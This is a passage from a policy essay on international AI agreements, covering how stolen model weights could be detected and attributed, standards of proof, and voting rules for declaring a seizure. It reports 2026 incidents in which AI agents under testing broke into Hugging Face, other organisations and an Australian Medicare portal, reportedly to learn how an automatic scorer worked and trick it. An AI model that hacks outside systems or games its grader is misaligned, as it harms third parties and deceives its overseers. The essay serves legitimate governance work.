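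If investigators can query a suspected copy, they can compare its answers with the original's on thousands of unusual prompts. The developer may also have trained the original to give odd answers to a few secret prompts. But a match does not prove theft. A model distilled from the original may give similar answers, and the draft definition of seizure excludes distillation. The suspected service might also be passing its customers' questions to the developer's model through ordinary accounts, and anyone who learned the secret prompts could train an unrelated model to give the same odd answers. A mismatch does not rule out theft either, because a thief can retrain a copy until it no longer matches.

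Comparing the weights is much more reliable. Models trained separately end up with different weights, even if they behave alike, so a close match across billions of weights would leave little doubt that one model came from the other. The match would usually survive compression and some retraining. But the comparison requires the suspected file, which the thief has no reason to hand over.

### Who did it, and for whom

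The Hugging Face case, described in OpenAI's technical report, shows how investigators can identify a culprit when both sides cooperate. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server, but it could not identify the attacker until OpenAI contacted it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

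A foreign intelligence service suspected of stealing an AI system would not compare its files with the victim's, so investigators would have to look at the intruders' tools, internet addresses and working hours, all of which an attacker can fake. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left traces in their software that pointed to North Korea. More than two years later, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

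Evidence from intercepted messages and human sources is harder to fake, but a government that has it may refuse to share it for fear of losing the source. The other members would then have to rely on that government's summary. Many would hesitate, because the American case about Iraq's weapons in 2003 also rested on secret intelligence and turned out to be wrong.

Investigators acting in good faith also make mistakes. Hugging Face corrected its account of third parties on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that the agents were taking, were not involved in OpenAI's use of it. An outside system involved in the attack bore the name of a different test, CyberGym, but an unknown third party had set it up and given it that label. Anyone who relied on such labels could have accused the wrong organisation.

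Motive is even harder to establish. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Five weeks later, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described an attempt to steal solutions. If experts who can read the agents' written reasoning disagree about their motive, a trigger should not depend on it.

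Proving that a state is responsible raises a legal question as well as a factual one. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including its intelligence services, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* it held that financing, arming and training the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. By that test, a state whose ministry paid hackers but let them choose their own targets might not be responsible for their theft of weights.

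Members of an AI agreement could more easily prove that a government knew about a stolen AI system than prove who stole it. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 is a precedent for holding a state responsible when it knew of a danger and failed to act. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The court never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because the mines could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. It also accepted that a victim may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence when the proof lies on another state's territory. Members could tell a government that a stolen copy is running in a named data centre in its country. If the government did nothing, they could show that it had known about the copy.

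### Copying takes hours, discovery takes weeks

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. At one gigabit a second, the transfer takes 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours 20 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, it takes about 23 hours. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would halve both transfer times.

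Three incidents from 2026 give an idea of how long discovery takes. In each, agents that an AI company was training or testing got into somebody else's systems, though none of the incidents involved the theft of weights.

| Incident | When it happened | When the AI company knew | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own monitoring |
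| Anthropic's security tests | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July, from Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI |

OpenAI had warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An alert on 27 June led its responders to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, the responders found a serious compromise of an internal system and took the system offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how important the communication between agents was, and testing resumed on 7 July. Only a third alert, on 19 July, led the company to its own agents. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

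Hugging Face was quicker to publish what it knew. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week. The company was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

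An OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June (19 June in Australia). According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

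OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. He said the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

The breach and the email were 84 days apart. In that time a thief could copy the 1.05-terabyte model at about 1.2 megabits a second, roughly what a video call uses. An alarm triggered by sudden large transfers would probably miss it. Developers can slow such a theft by limiting the total traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights. With a limit of one megabit a second, a full copy would take 97 days to get out over the network.

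Companies can also learn to notice breaches faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. Searching old records is slower and very expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 AI chips.

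But 48 hours is still twice as long as the slower of the two copying times. OpenAI was also reporting its own agents, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try to stay hidden. Members should therefore expect the first copy to be gone before they hear of the theft.

### How much one alarm proves

Acting quickly means relying on incomplete evidence, and a single alarm is weaker evidence than most people expect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious events, such as unusual data transfers, are real thefts, and that an indicator flags 90% of the thefts and 5% of the harmless events. It would flag 18 thefts and 49 of the 980 harmless events, so the probability that any one alarm is a real theft would be about 27% (18 of 67).

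If investigators then apply a second indicator, equally accurate and independent of the first, to those 67 events, it will flag about 16 of the 18 thefts and two or three of the 49 harmless events. The probability that an event flagged by both indicators is a theft is then about 87%. A third such indicator would raise it to about 99%.

The second indicator adds much less if it tends to fail for the same reasons as the first. A large backup to a new site, for example, could set off alarms about both the volume of data and the address. If the second indicator gave a false alarm for half the harmless events that set off the first, the probability would rise only to about 40%. Two alarms that draw on the same log are also worth little if an intruder can edit it.

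The result depends heavily on how common real thefts are among the events examined. The assumed 2% suits events already flagged as suspicious. In Anthropic's review, only about one run in 23,500 had led to a break-in. An indicator with the same error rates, applied to all 141,006 runs, would have produced about 7,050 false alarms and five or six true ones. Even after three independent positive results, the probability of a break-in would have been only about 20%.

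Requiring more evidence also means missing more thefts. In the example with 1,000 events, one indicator misses two of the 20 thefts, a rule that requires two positive results misses about four, and a rule that requires three misses more than five. Each further check also takes time.

The right standard therefore depends on what members intend to do. Let B be the harm they prevent by acting on a real theft, C the harm they cause by acting on a false alarm, and p the probability that the theft is real. Acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). If a warning prevents ten times as much harm when justified as it causes when mistaken, it is worth sending when p is above about 9%. If cutting off a data centre's supply of chips prevents as much harm when justified as it causes when mistaken, p must be above 50%. If punishing an innocent government does nine times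 as much harm as punishing a guilty one prevents, p must be above 90%.

On these figures, one positive result justifies a warning and two justify restricting a suspected copy's computing power. Two would not justify punishing a government, and members would have to identify the culprit first. If they are 87% sure that the weights left, 80% sure that, if so, a particular group took them, and 90% sure that, if that group did, its government ordered the theft, they should be only about 63% sure that the government is responsible. A single standard of proof for every response tier would be too strict for warnings or too lax for sanctions.

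The error rates of real indicators are unknown. Without a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model, nobody can measure how often an alarm detects one. Developers could learn more by staging thefts of dummy files without telling the staff who monitor the alarms, and sharing the results with inspectors.

### Checking a claim without exposing the weights

A laboratory that reports a theft has to convince foreign governments, some of which would like a copy of the model themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a way for one country to test another's model without seeing it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals the data to neither. They propose it for evaluating models, but inspectors could adapt it to a theft:

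1. When the developer registers a system, it deposits a hash of the weights with the inspectors.
2. After a reported theft, it loads the encrypted weights into the protected environment, which computes the hash again and so confirms that this is the registered model.
3. The inspectors load the suspected copy or, if they could only question it, a record of its answers.
4. An approved program compares the two and tests the original for the listed dangerous abilities. It releases only a measure of similarity and the test results.

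Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist well-resourced states. Members would also have to trust whoever made the chip. They could reduce the risk by keeping the machine in a room that both sides guard, with no outside connection, and destroying the machine's storage afterwards.

Two organisations can compare evidence in a similar way. If each hashes its list of stolen or suspicious credentials, they can compare the hashes to find the entries they share while keeping the rest secret. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have found their two shared credentials this way. The method works for long random passwords, but ordinary internet addresses are few enough that a computer could hash them all and read the other side's list. Comparing addresses safely therefore requires more complex cryptography.

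Outside investigators have examined an AI company's internal records before. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, including the agents' raw reasoning, and published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked for the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Inspectors under an agreement should be able to choose for themselves which dates to examine.

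Inspecting a suspect is harder than inspecting a victim, because a government that has stolen weights can refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that members could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That goes too far if the refusal is the only evidence, since an innocent government may have military secrets in the building to be inspected. Members could instead treat refusal as a breach of the duty to admit inspectors, and as one indication of theft among others.

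### Which methods are ready

Research on verifying AI agreements focuses mostly on how to check whether states comply with limits on developing or deploying AI. Many of the same methods could help inspectors find out whether a data centre is running a stolen model. The table draws on the assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could add after a theft | Readiness |
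|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | The location of a copy, or the names of those who ordered the theft | Usable with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how effective they would be |
| Visits to data centres | A count of the chips, and cameras to show whether any leave | Possible immediately if the host state admits inspectors |
| Security features built into chips | A record of what the chips ran | Technical problems unsolved, and insecure chips may need replacing |
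| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | A check on whether the chips did only the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but need development and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of undeclared work | Technical problems unsolved |

In a working paper that had not gone through peer review, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the methods in the last three rows until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. They judged that the vast majority of the approaches they examined still needed years of research, and that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology.

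Better technology would still leave a gap, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A thief might need that many chips to run thousands of copies or to train the stolen model further, but one copy for planning cyberattacks needs only a single server, since a server with eight of the latest chips has enough memory to hold 1.05 terabytes. Only people are likely to reveal such a copy, and a small, loyal team in an intelligence service may never produce a whistleblower.

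An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on developers' records, inspections, informants and intelligence. It should not make any response conditional on chip monitoring that does not yet exist.

### Wording the standard of proof

The following wording sets out the kinds of evidence, the standards and the time limits.

> A developer that has reason to suspect a seizure must preserve its records and inform the members within 48 hours, even if it does not yet know what happened. The members make separate findings on whether weights left the developer or command of a system changed, which system was involved, who carried out the seizure, and whether a state ordered it or knowingly allows a seized copy to run. Evidence may include access logs, network records, comparisons of models, inspections, testimony and intelligence. One credible indication that weights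 left or command changed is enough for warnings and assistance. Measures against a suspected copy require two independent indications of this, and evidence that the system's identification is more likely right than wrong. Measures against a state require, in addition, clear and convincing evidence that it ordered the seizure or knowingly allows a seized copy to run. Indications are independent only if no single person, system or error is likely to have produced them all. A member's refusal to admit inspectors counts as one indication against it, but is never enough alone. Inspectors give their first findings within 72 hours of the developer's report and correct them whenever the evidence changes.

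The 48-hour deadline matches what OpenAI achieved in New South Wales and is shorter than the deadlines for most incidents in the American and European rules. The 72-hour deadline for first findings is a guess. It would be too short for a full investigation, since METR and Redwood Research published theirs more than six weeks after the attack, but inspectors could probably examine the main logs and question the engineers in that time.

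*Clear and convincing* is a standard from American civil law, stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. It has no agreed percentage, but the 90% in the example above is a reasonable reading. The clause does not require a finding on (c) before members act against a state, because members may be able to show that its government is knowingly sheltering a copy even if they do not know who stole it.

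Under this wording, members could respond to the intruder who locks out a developer's engineers and erases the network records. The erased records are a weak indication that he copied the weights, because an intruder who only wanted to cause disruption might also erase them to hide what he did. The members would receive a warning and start looking for a copy. The developer's internet provider keeps its own traffic records on machines that the intruder probably never reached. If those records show that about a terabyte left the data centre during the six hours he was in control, the members have their second indication.

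## Choosing who declares the event and by what vote

Even with two independent indications that weights were copied, somebody has to decide whether they are enough. The accused government will dispute the evidence, and its allies may side with it. If the agreement does not say who decides, each member will decide for itself, and those that feel least threatened by the stolen model will probably wait.

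### Five ways to decide

Imagine an agreement with twelve members, one of which may have stolen a model from another. The table compares five ways of declaring the event, assuming all twelve may vote.

| Who decides | Speed | Who can block a true declaration | What a false declaration would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Hours | Nobody | One government, though it binds only itself |
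| All members together | Days if they agree, otherwise never | Any one member | All twelve |
| Two thirds of the members | Days, if their ambassadors are always on call | Any five members | Any eight |
| An expert or director | Days | Nobody formally, though governments can put pressure on the director | One official who is mistaken or under pressure |
| Nobody, because listed facts have automatic effect | Immediate, once somebody has established the facts | Whoever is supposed to establish them | One convincing forgery |

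Requiring unanimity protects members best against false accusations, but it lets a member that has stolen an AI system veto the declaration. States also use such vetoes when they have done nothing wrong. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries at a conference in Geneva in November wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly. All the member states had to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The conference settled for two more years of work on proposals that might turn out to be optional.

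When a decision must be unanimous, excluding the accused state from the vote helps only if none of its allies will veto the finding. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the other governments must agree unanimously that a member has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values before they can suspend its voting rights. When both Poland and Hungary faced proceedings, each promised to veto a finding against the other.

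Even if a trigger takes effect automatically, someone must still decide whether the event has happened, and that decision can be political. American law cuts off most aid to a government when its army has overthrown an elected leader. After Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to determine whether a coup had taken place, so it made no determination.

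A drafter can also reverse the vote, so that a measure goes ahead unless enough members oppose it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory. The inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member is known to have demanded one, so nobody knows how well the voting rule would work.

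The UN Security Council's Resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme, reversed the effect of the veto. If a participant in the nuclear deal reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not prevent this but refused to recognise the result. The United States had tried the same procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council held that it no longer had the right. An AI agreement with a similar procedure should therefore specify who may start it.

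### How the health regulations divide the work

The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has joined, separate the duty to report an event from the power to declare an emergency. A state that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it, using four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
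4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A government must therefore report a serious and unusual outbreak even if it does not yet know whether the disease will spread. For four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, and ask the government concerned to verify them.

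The WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations require the Director-General to consult the affected state and a committee of outside experts, but neither can veto the decision. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, although nine members of the committee opposed doing so and six supported it.

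A single decision-maker can be slow. The WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, when the disease had reached several countries. During a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the expert committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. The regulations set a deadline for states to report but do not set one for the Director-General to decide.

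States also have a reason not to report. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, although its scientists had done what the regulations are meant to encourage. A government whose leading laboratory has lost a model might similarly fear that customers will leave or that rivals will learn how weak the laboratory's security was. An AI agreement could reduce that fear by offering help to states that report promptly and barring sanctions based on their reports.

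The two-out-of-four rule would be more useful for deciding when a director must open a case than for deciding when a developer must report an AI theft, because the draft standard of proof already requires developers to report on suspicion alone. The four questions could be whether the weights or command of the system have passed to someone else, whether the system has a listed dangerous ability, whether the developer can no longer stop a copy, and whether the copy or its effects have crossed a border. The director would have to investigate if the answer to any two was yes, even if nobody could answer the others.

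Powerful states can also remove a director they dislike. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its head, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post. A single fixed term would help a little, because a director who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone.

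### How NATO consults

NATO's treaty sets a much lower threshold for consultation than for action. Under Article 4, the allies consult whenever any one of them believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. That ally does not have to prove the threat, and the others cannot refuse to consult. Allies had invoked the article nine times by the end of September 2025.

The consultations can lead to action quickly. Russian drones entered Poland's airspace on the night of 9 September 2025, and the allies consulted the next day. On 12 September NATO announced a new operation to strengthen its eastern defences, without invoking Article 5 or deciding whether the drones amounted to an armed attack.

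NATO takes decisions by consensus, so one ally can hold up any action that follows consultation. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, France, Germany and Belgium blocked planning for the defence of Turkey because they thought it would make war look inevitable. The deadlock continued after Turkey invoked Article 4. Six days later, the allies moved the decision to the Defence Planning Committee, where France did not sit, and Germany and Belgium gave way. A voting rule is badly designed if members need a procedural workaround to help one of their own.

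NATO's members have deliberately left vague how serious a cyber attack must be to trigger Article 5, and have never published a figure for damage or deaths. In 2014 they declared that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke the article, and that the North Atlantic Council would decide "on a case-by-case basis". In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together count as an armed attack.

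Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 in 2022, after a cyber attack that it blamed on Iran disabled many of its government's online services. It decided against doing so and broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. The policy's vagueness let Albania respond without forcing thirty governments to say whether they considered the incident an attack on them all, but it also left unclear what they would have said.

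For stolen weights, the right to call a meeting is worth copying almost unchanged. NATO's consensus rule is less suitable because it was designed for attacks from outside the alliance. An AI agreement that included both the United States and China would have the most likely suspects as members, and under a consensus rule they could block a declaration.

### Votes in MacAskill's international project

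Weighted voting can also give one member a veto. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes such a system in detail, though he presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Under his proposal, a group of democracies would develop AGI together and ban large training runs outside the project. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites.

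There would be nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% |

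An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States can make it alone. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty at the end of the proposal, major decisions include enforcing the project's agreements, releasing a model's weights, and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing.

If American leaders took sole command of the project's model, everyone else together would have 48% of the votes, short of the 66.7% needed to enforce the agreement. They could not act against the United States even if they were unanimous. The rule works better against non-members. A non-member that carries out cyber attacks on members can lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade. The United States and the other eight founders together have 67% of the votes, just enough to decide this without anyone else.

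The American share of the votes could be higher than 52%, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23% tranche, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. It would lose that power if other countries bought slightly more than one of the tranche's 23 percentage points, since 52/78 is exactly two thirds. MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of votes as well as of equity, which suggests that he did not intend this result. A treaty would have to specify whether shares without votes count towards the total.

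As a further safeguard, the main text of the proposal requires major decisions to have the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine) as well as two thirds of the votes. The United States would therefore need five other founding members to agree, however many shares companies bought. The draft treaty omits this condition. Even with it, the other members could block the United States but could not reach the two thirds of the votes needed to act against it.

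MacAskill deals with that gap through hardware and encryption. The project's data centres, half of them in the United States, would have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding member. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would take at least six of the nine founders. Both measures are meant to guard against an American takeover of the data centres once the project has built AGI. The other founders could then shut the system down and withhold their parts of the weights without having to win a vote. But the draft treaty does not mention the switches or the encryption.

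Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. The computers need the decrypted weights to run the model, so soldiers who held the building might copy the weights or disconnect the switch. The founders would therefore have to act within minutes or hours.

The switches could also be abused. If every founder can use one alone, a single prime minister could halt the whole project over a trade dispute. Bostrom's version, in which the data centres stop only when enough countries withhold their messages, reduces that risk but is slower to use. Either way, the governments still need to agree beforehand on what would justify using a switch.

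### Precise triggers and deliberate ambiguity

Governments often prefer not to say exactly what would make them act. But a reluctant government can use an undefined term as an excuse for doing nothing, as the dispute over Venezuela at the Organization of American States showed. A precise definition makes this harder. It also saves time and protects the innocent, because a hostile member cannot easily stretch a list of facts into a pretext.

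The argument for ambiguity is that thieves could exploit a precise rule. If the agreement covers only models with certain abilities, an intelligence service can steal one that falls just short of having them. If it specifies what evidence the members need, intruders know which records to erase. A list of dangerous abilities may also be out of date within months.

A public commitment can also trap the government that makes it. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". When a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus a year later, he had to choose between a military strike he did not want and a loss of credibility. A Russian proposal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons gave him an alternative, but the episode made many governments warier of setting red lines.

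To compare what each approach deters, suppose that a thief would gain 60 units from a grave theft and 30 from a lesser one, and would lose 100 units if there were a collective response.

- Under a precise rule that covers only grave thefts, a thief who expects the members to keep their word would lose 40 by committing one. A lesser theft would gain it 30, because the members would not respond.
- Under a vague rule, suppose the thief sees an even chance of a response to either theft. The expected cost is 50, so the lesser theft would lose it 20, but the grave one would still gain it 10.

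On these invented figures, a precise rule prevents the grave thefts and a vague one prevents the lesser thefts. The vague rule is more effective if the thief thinks a response is more likely after a grave theft, which is a reasonable belief. The precise rule is less effective if the thief doubts that the members will keep a precise promise.

An agreement can use both a precise definition and discretion. The grave event needs a precise definition because it creates duties, and members will look for ways out of a burdensome duty. Below that threshold, members could keep the right to consult and respond as they see fit, without specifying in advance when they would.

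Stauffacher (2026) points out in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that bank regulators similarly combine numbers with judgement. They identify the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy partly by size and partly by judging how complex and how hard to replace each one is. For AI, Stauffacher proposes a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, combined with demonstrated capability, and would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review it regularly. The panel would then help decide which systems are covered before any theft, when nobody knew whom the decision would favour.

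### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is the closest thing they have to a common trigger. In early December they still appeared to be building it, and public accounts did not define an incident.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council writing of "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the two phrases may mean the same thing. But if a binding text used "SI incidents", a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that a stolen model was not superintelligent.

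According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the US and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text would define an incident, giving a stolen model as his first example, and who would sit at each end of the channel.

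Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not answer his point. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, says the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, records only Xi's call for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

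The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* treats the missing definition as a serious weakness. It argues that the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, and that a hotline without a threshold leaves both sides unsure when to call. But the hotline agreement did not list the incidents that required a call. The two governments waited until 1971 to promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A hotline can therefore be set up before its triggers are defined, although an eight-year gap would be far too long for AI.

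Even a well-defined channel would only carry warnings. If an American laboratory suspected a Chinese service of stealing its model, the call would go to the suspect's own government. The call could still be useful, because Beijing might not have known about the operation, or might want to show that an attack by a runaway AI agent was not deliberate. But neither side could declare the event on behalf of other states.

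### Who would decide under recent proposals

Most recent proposals for AI agreements concentrate on preventing dangerous development, so they are more informative about institutions than about theft. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that the constraints can be designed so that outsiders can verify and independently audit them. Such audits would give a declaring body much better evidence than one government's word, but governments are unlikely to let auditors, whose role is to establish facts, decide on sanctions.

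Some draft agreements would report the facts to a council of states. Under *Article IX* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, verification reports would go to an Executive Council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Their involvement would make the agreement far more powerful, but it would also make a declaration against either country very difficult, whatever the formal voting rule.

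Smaller powers want a more inclusive body. According to The Tribune, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called in September for the UN to consider such a body, which could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) counts more than 30 leaders by the end of October. Their trigger would be an advance in the capabilities of AI systems, whoever controls them, so the theft of an existing model would not set it off. But a body that can summon governments at short notice could also respond to thefts.

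Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, proposes a standards organisation that would certify states instead of inspecting companies. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of his December article in Foreign Affairs, compares the organisation with the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks then avoid those countries without waiting for a treaty. A similar list could discourage chip makers from supplying a state that shelters stolen models. Such a list is better suited to a persistent regulatory failure than to a theft, because assessing a government's regulation takes much longer than a stolen copy takes to spread.

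The United States may not accept any of these bodies. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council. The same article warns that deciding by consensus is too slow. UN experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms.

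### Wording the declaration

The following wording gives different decisions to different people, depending on how much harm a mistake would do.

> Any member may call a meeting about a suspected seizure, and the council must meet within 24 hours. Every member sits on the council and has one vote. Within 24 hours of the inspectors' first findings, the director declares whether a seizure has caused serious impairment, and gives reasons. Measures against a suspected copy start 48 hours after the declaration unless two thirds of the council vote to stop them. Measures against a state start only if two thirds of the council vote for them. A state accused of a seizure, or of sheltering a seized copy, has no vote on the case. The state whose developer lost the system has no vote on measures against another state. The director serves a single term of six years. If the director is a citizen of either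 of these states, a deputy from a third state decides.

Under a rule modelled on NATO's Article 4, any member may call a meeting without offering proof or showing that the event meets a definition. This preserves some useful ambiguity about lesser events. Warnings and help for the developer need not wait for the meeting, because one credible indication is enough to justify them.

The director decides only whether the event meets the threshold, which is mostly a technical matter. The director has a deadline, unlike the WHO's Director-General. If the inspectors have found too little by then, the director should say so and make a new declaration when the evidence improves.

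The reversed vote applies to measures against a suspected copy, such as cutting off its supply of chips. With twelve members and the accused excluded from voting, the measures would go ahead unless at least eight of the other eleven opposed them.

*Measures against a state* require a positive vote because a mistake would do more damage. With the accuser and the accused excluded, ten members could vote. Seven would have to agree, so four could block the measures. Allies of a powerful state might well do so, leaving the members with only measures against the copy and whatever each government chose to do by itself. A vote in favour would not make every measure lawful, since the use of force has its own rules.

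The deadlines allow six days between the developer's report and the start of measures against a copy, with three for the inspectors, one for the director and two for the council. If the developer takes the full 48 hours to report its suspicion, the total is eight days. That is faster than NATO's three weeks in 2001, but much slower than the few hours a thief may need to copy the model.

Washington would probably object most to the equal votes. The United States hosts many leading laboratories, so it would often be the victim. The reversed vote would then help it, because the thief's allies could not easily stop the members from acting. But the same rule would apply if an American president seized a laboratory, and he would need eight other governments to side with him to stop a response. MacAskill's weighted votes would be more acceptable to Washington, but they would leave the other members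 unable to act collectively against such a president.

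## Matching the response to the event

Once the members know that a stolen copy exists, or which state took it, they have to choose a response. They can rarely be sure of recovering every copy, so the response has to limit what the thief does with the model and make further thefts less attractive.

### Six tiers of response

| Tier | What it can achieve once a copy exists | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
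| Notification and consultation | Other states look for the copy and prepare for its use | Few, apart from laws on official and commercial secrets |
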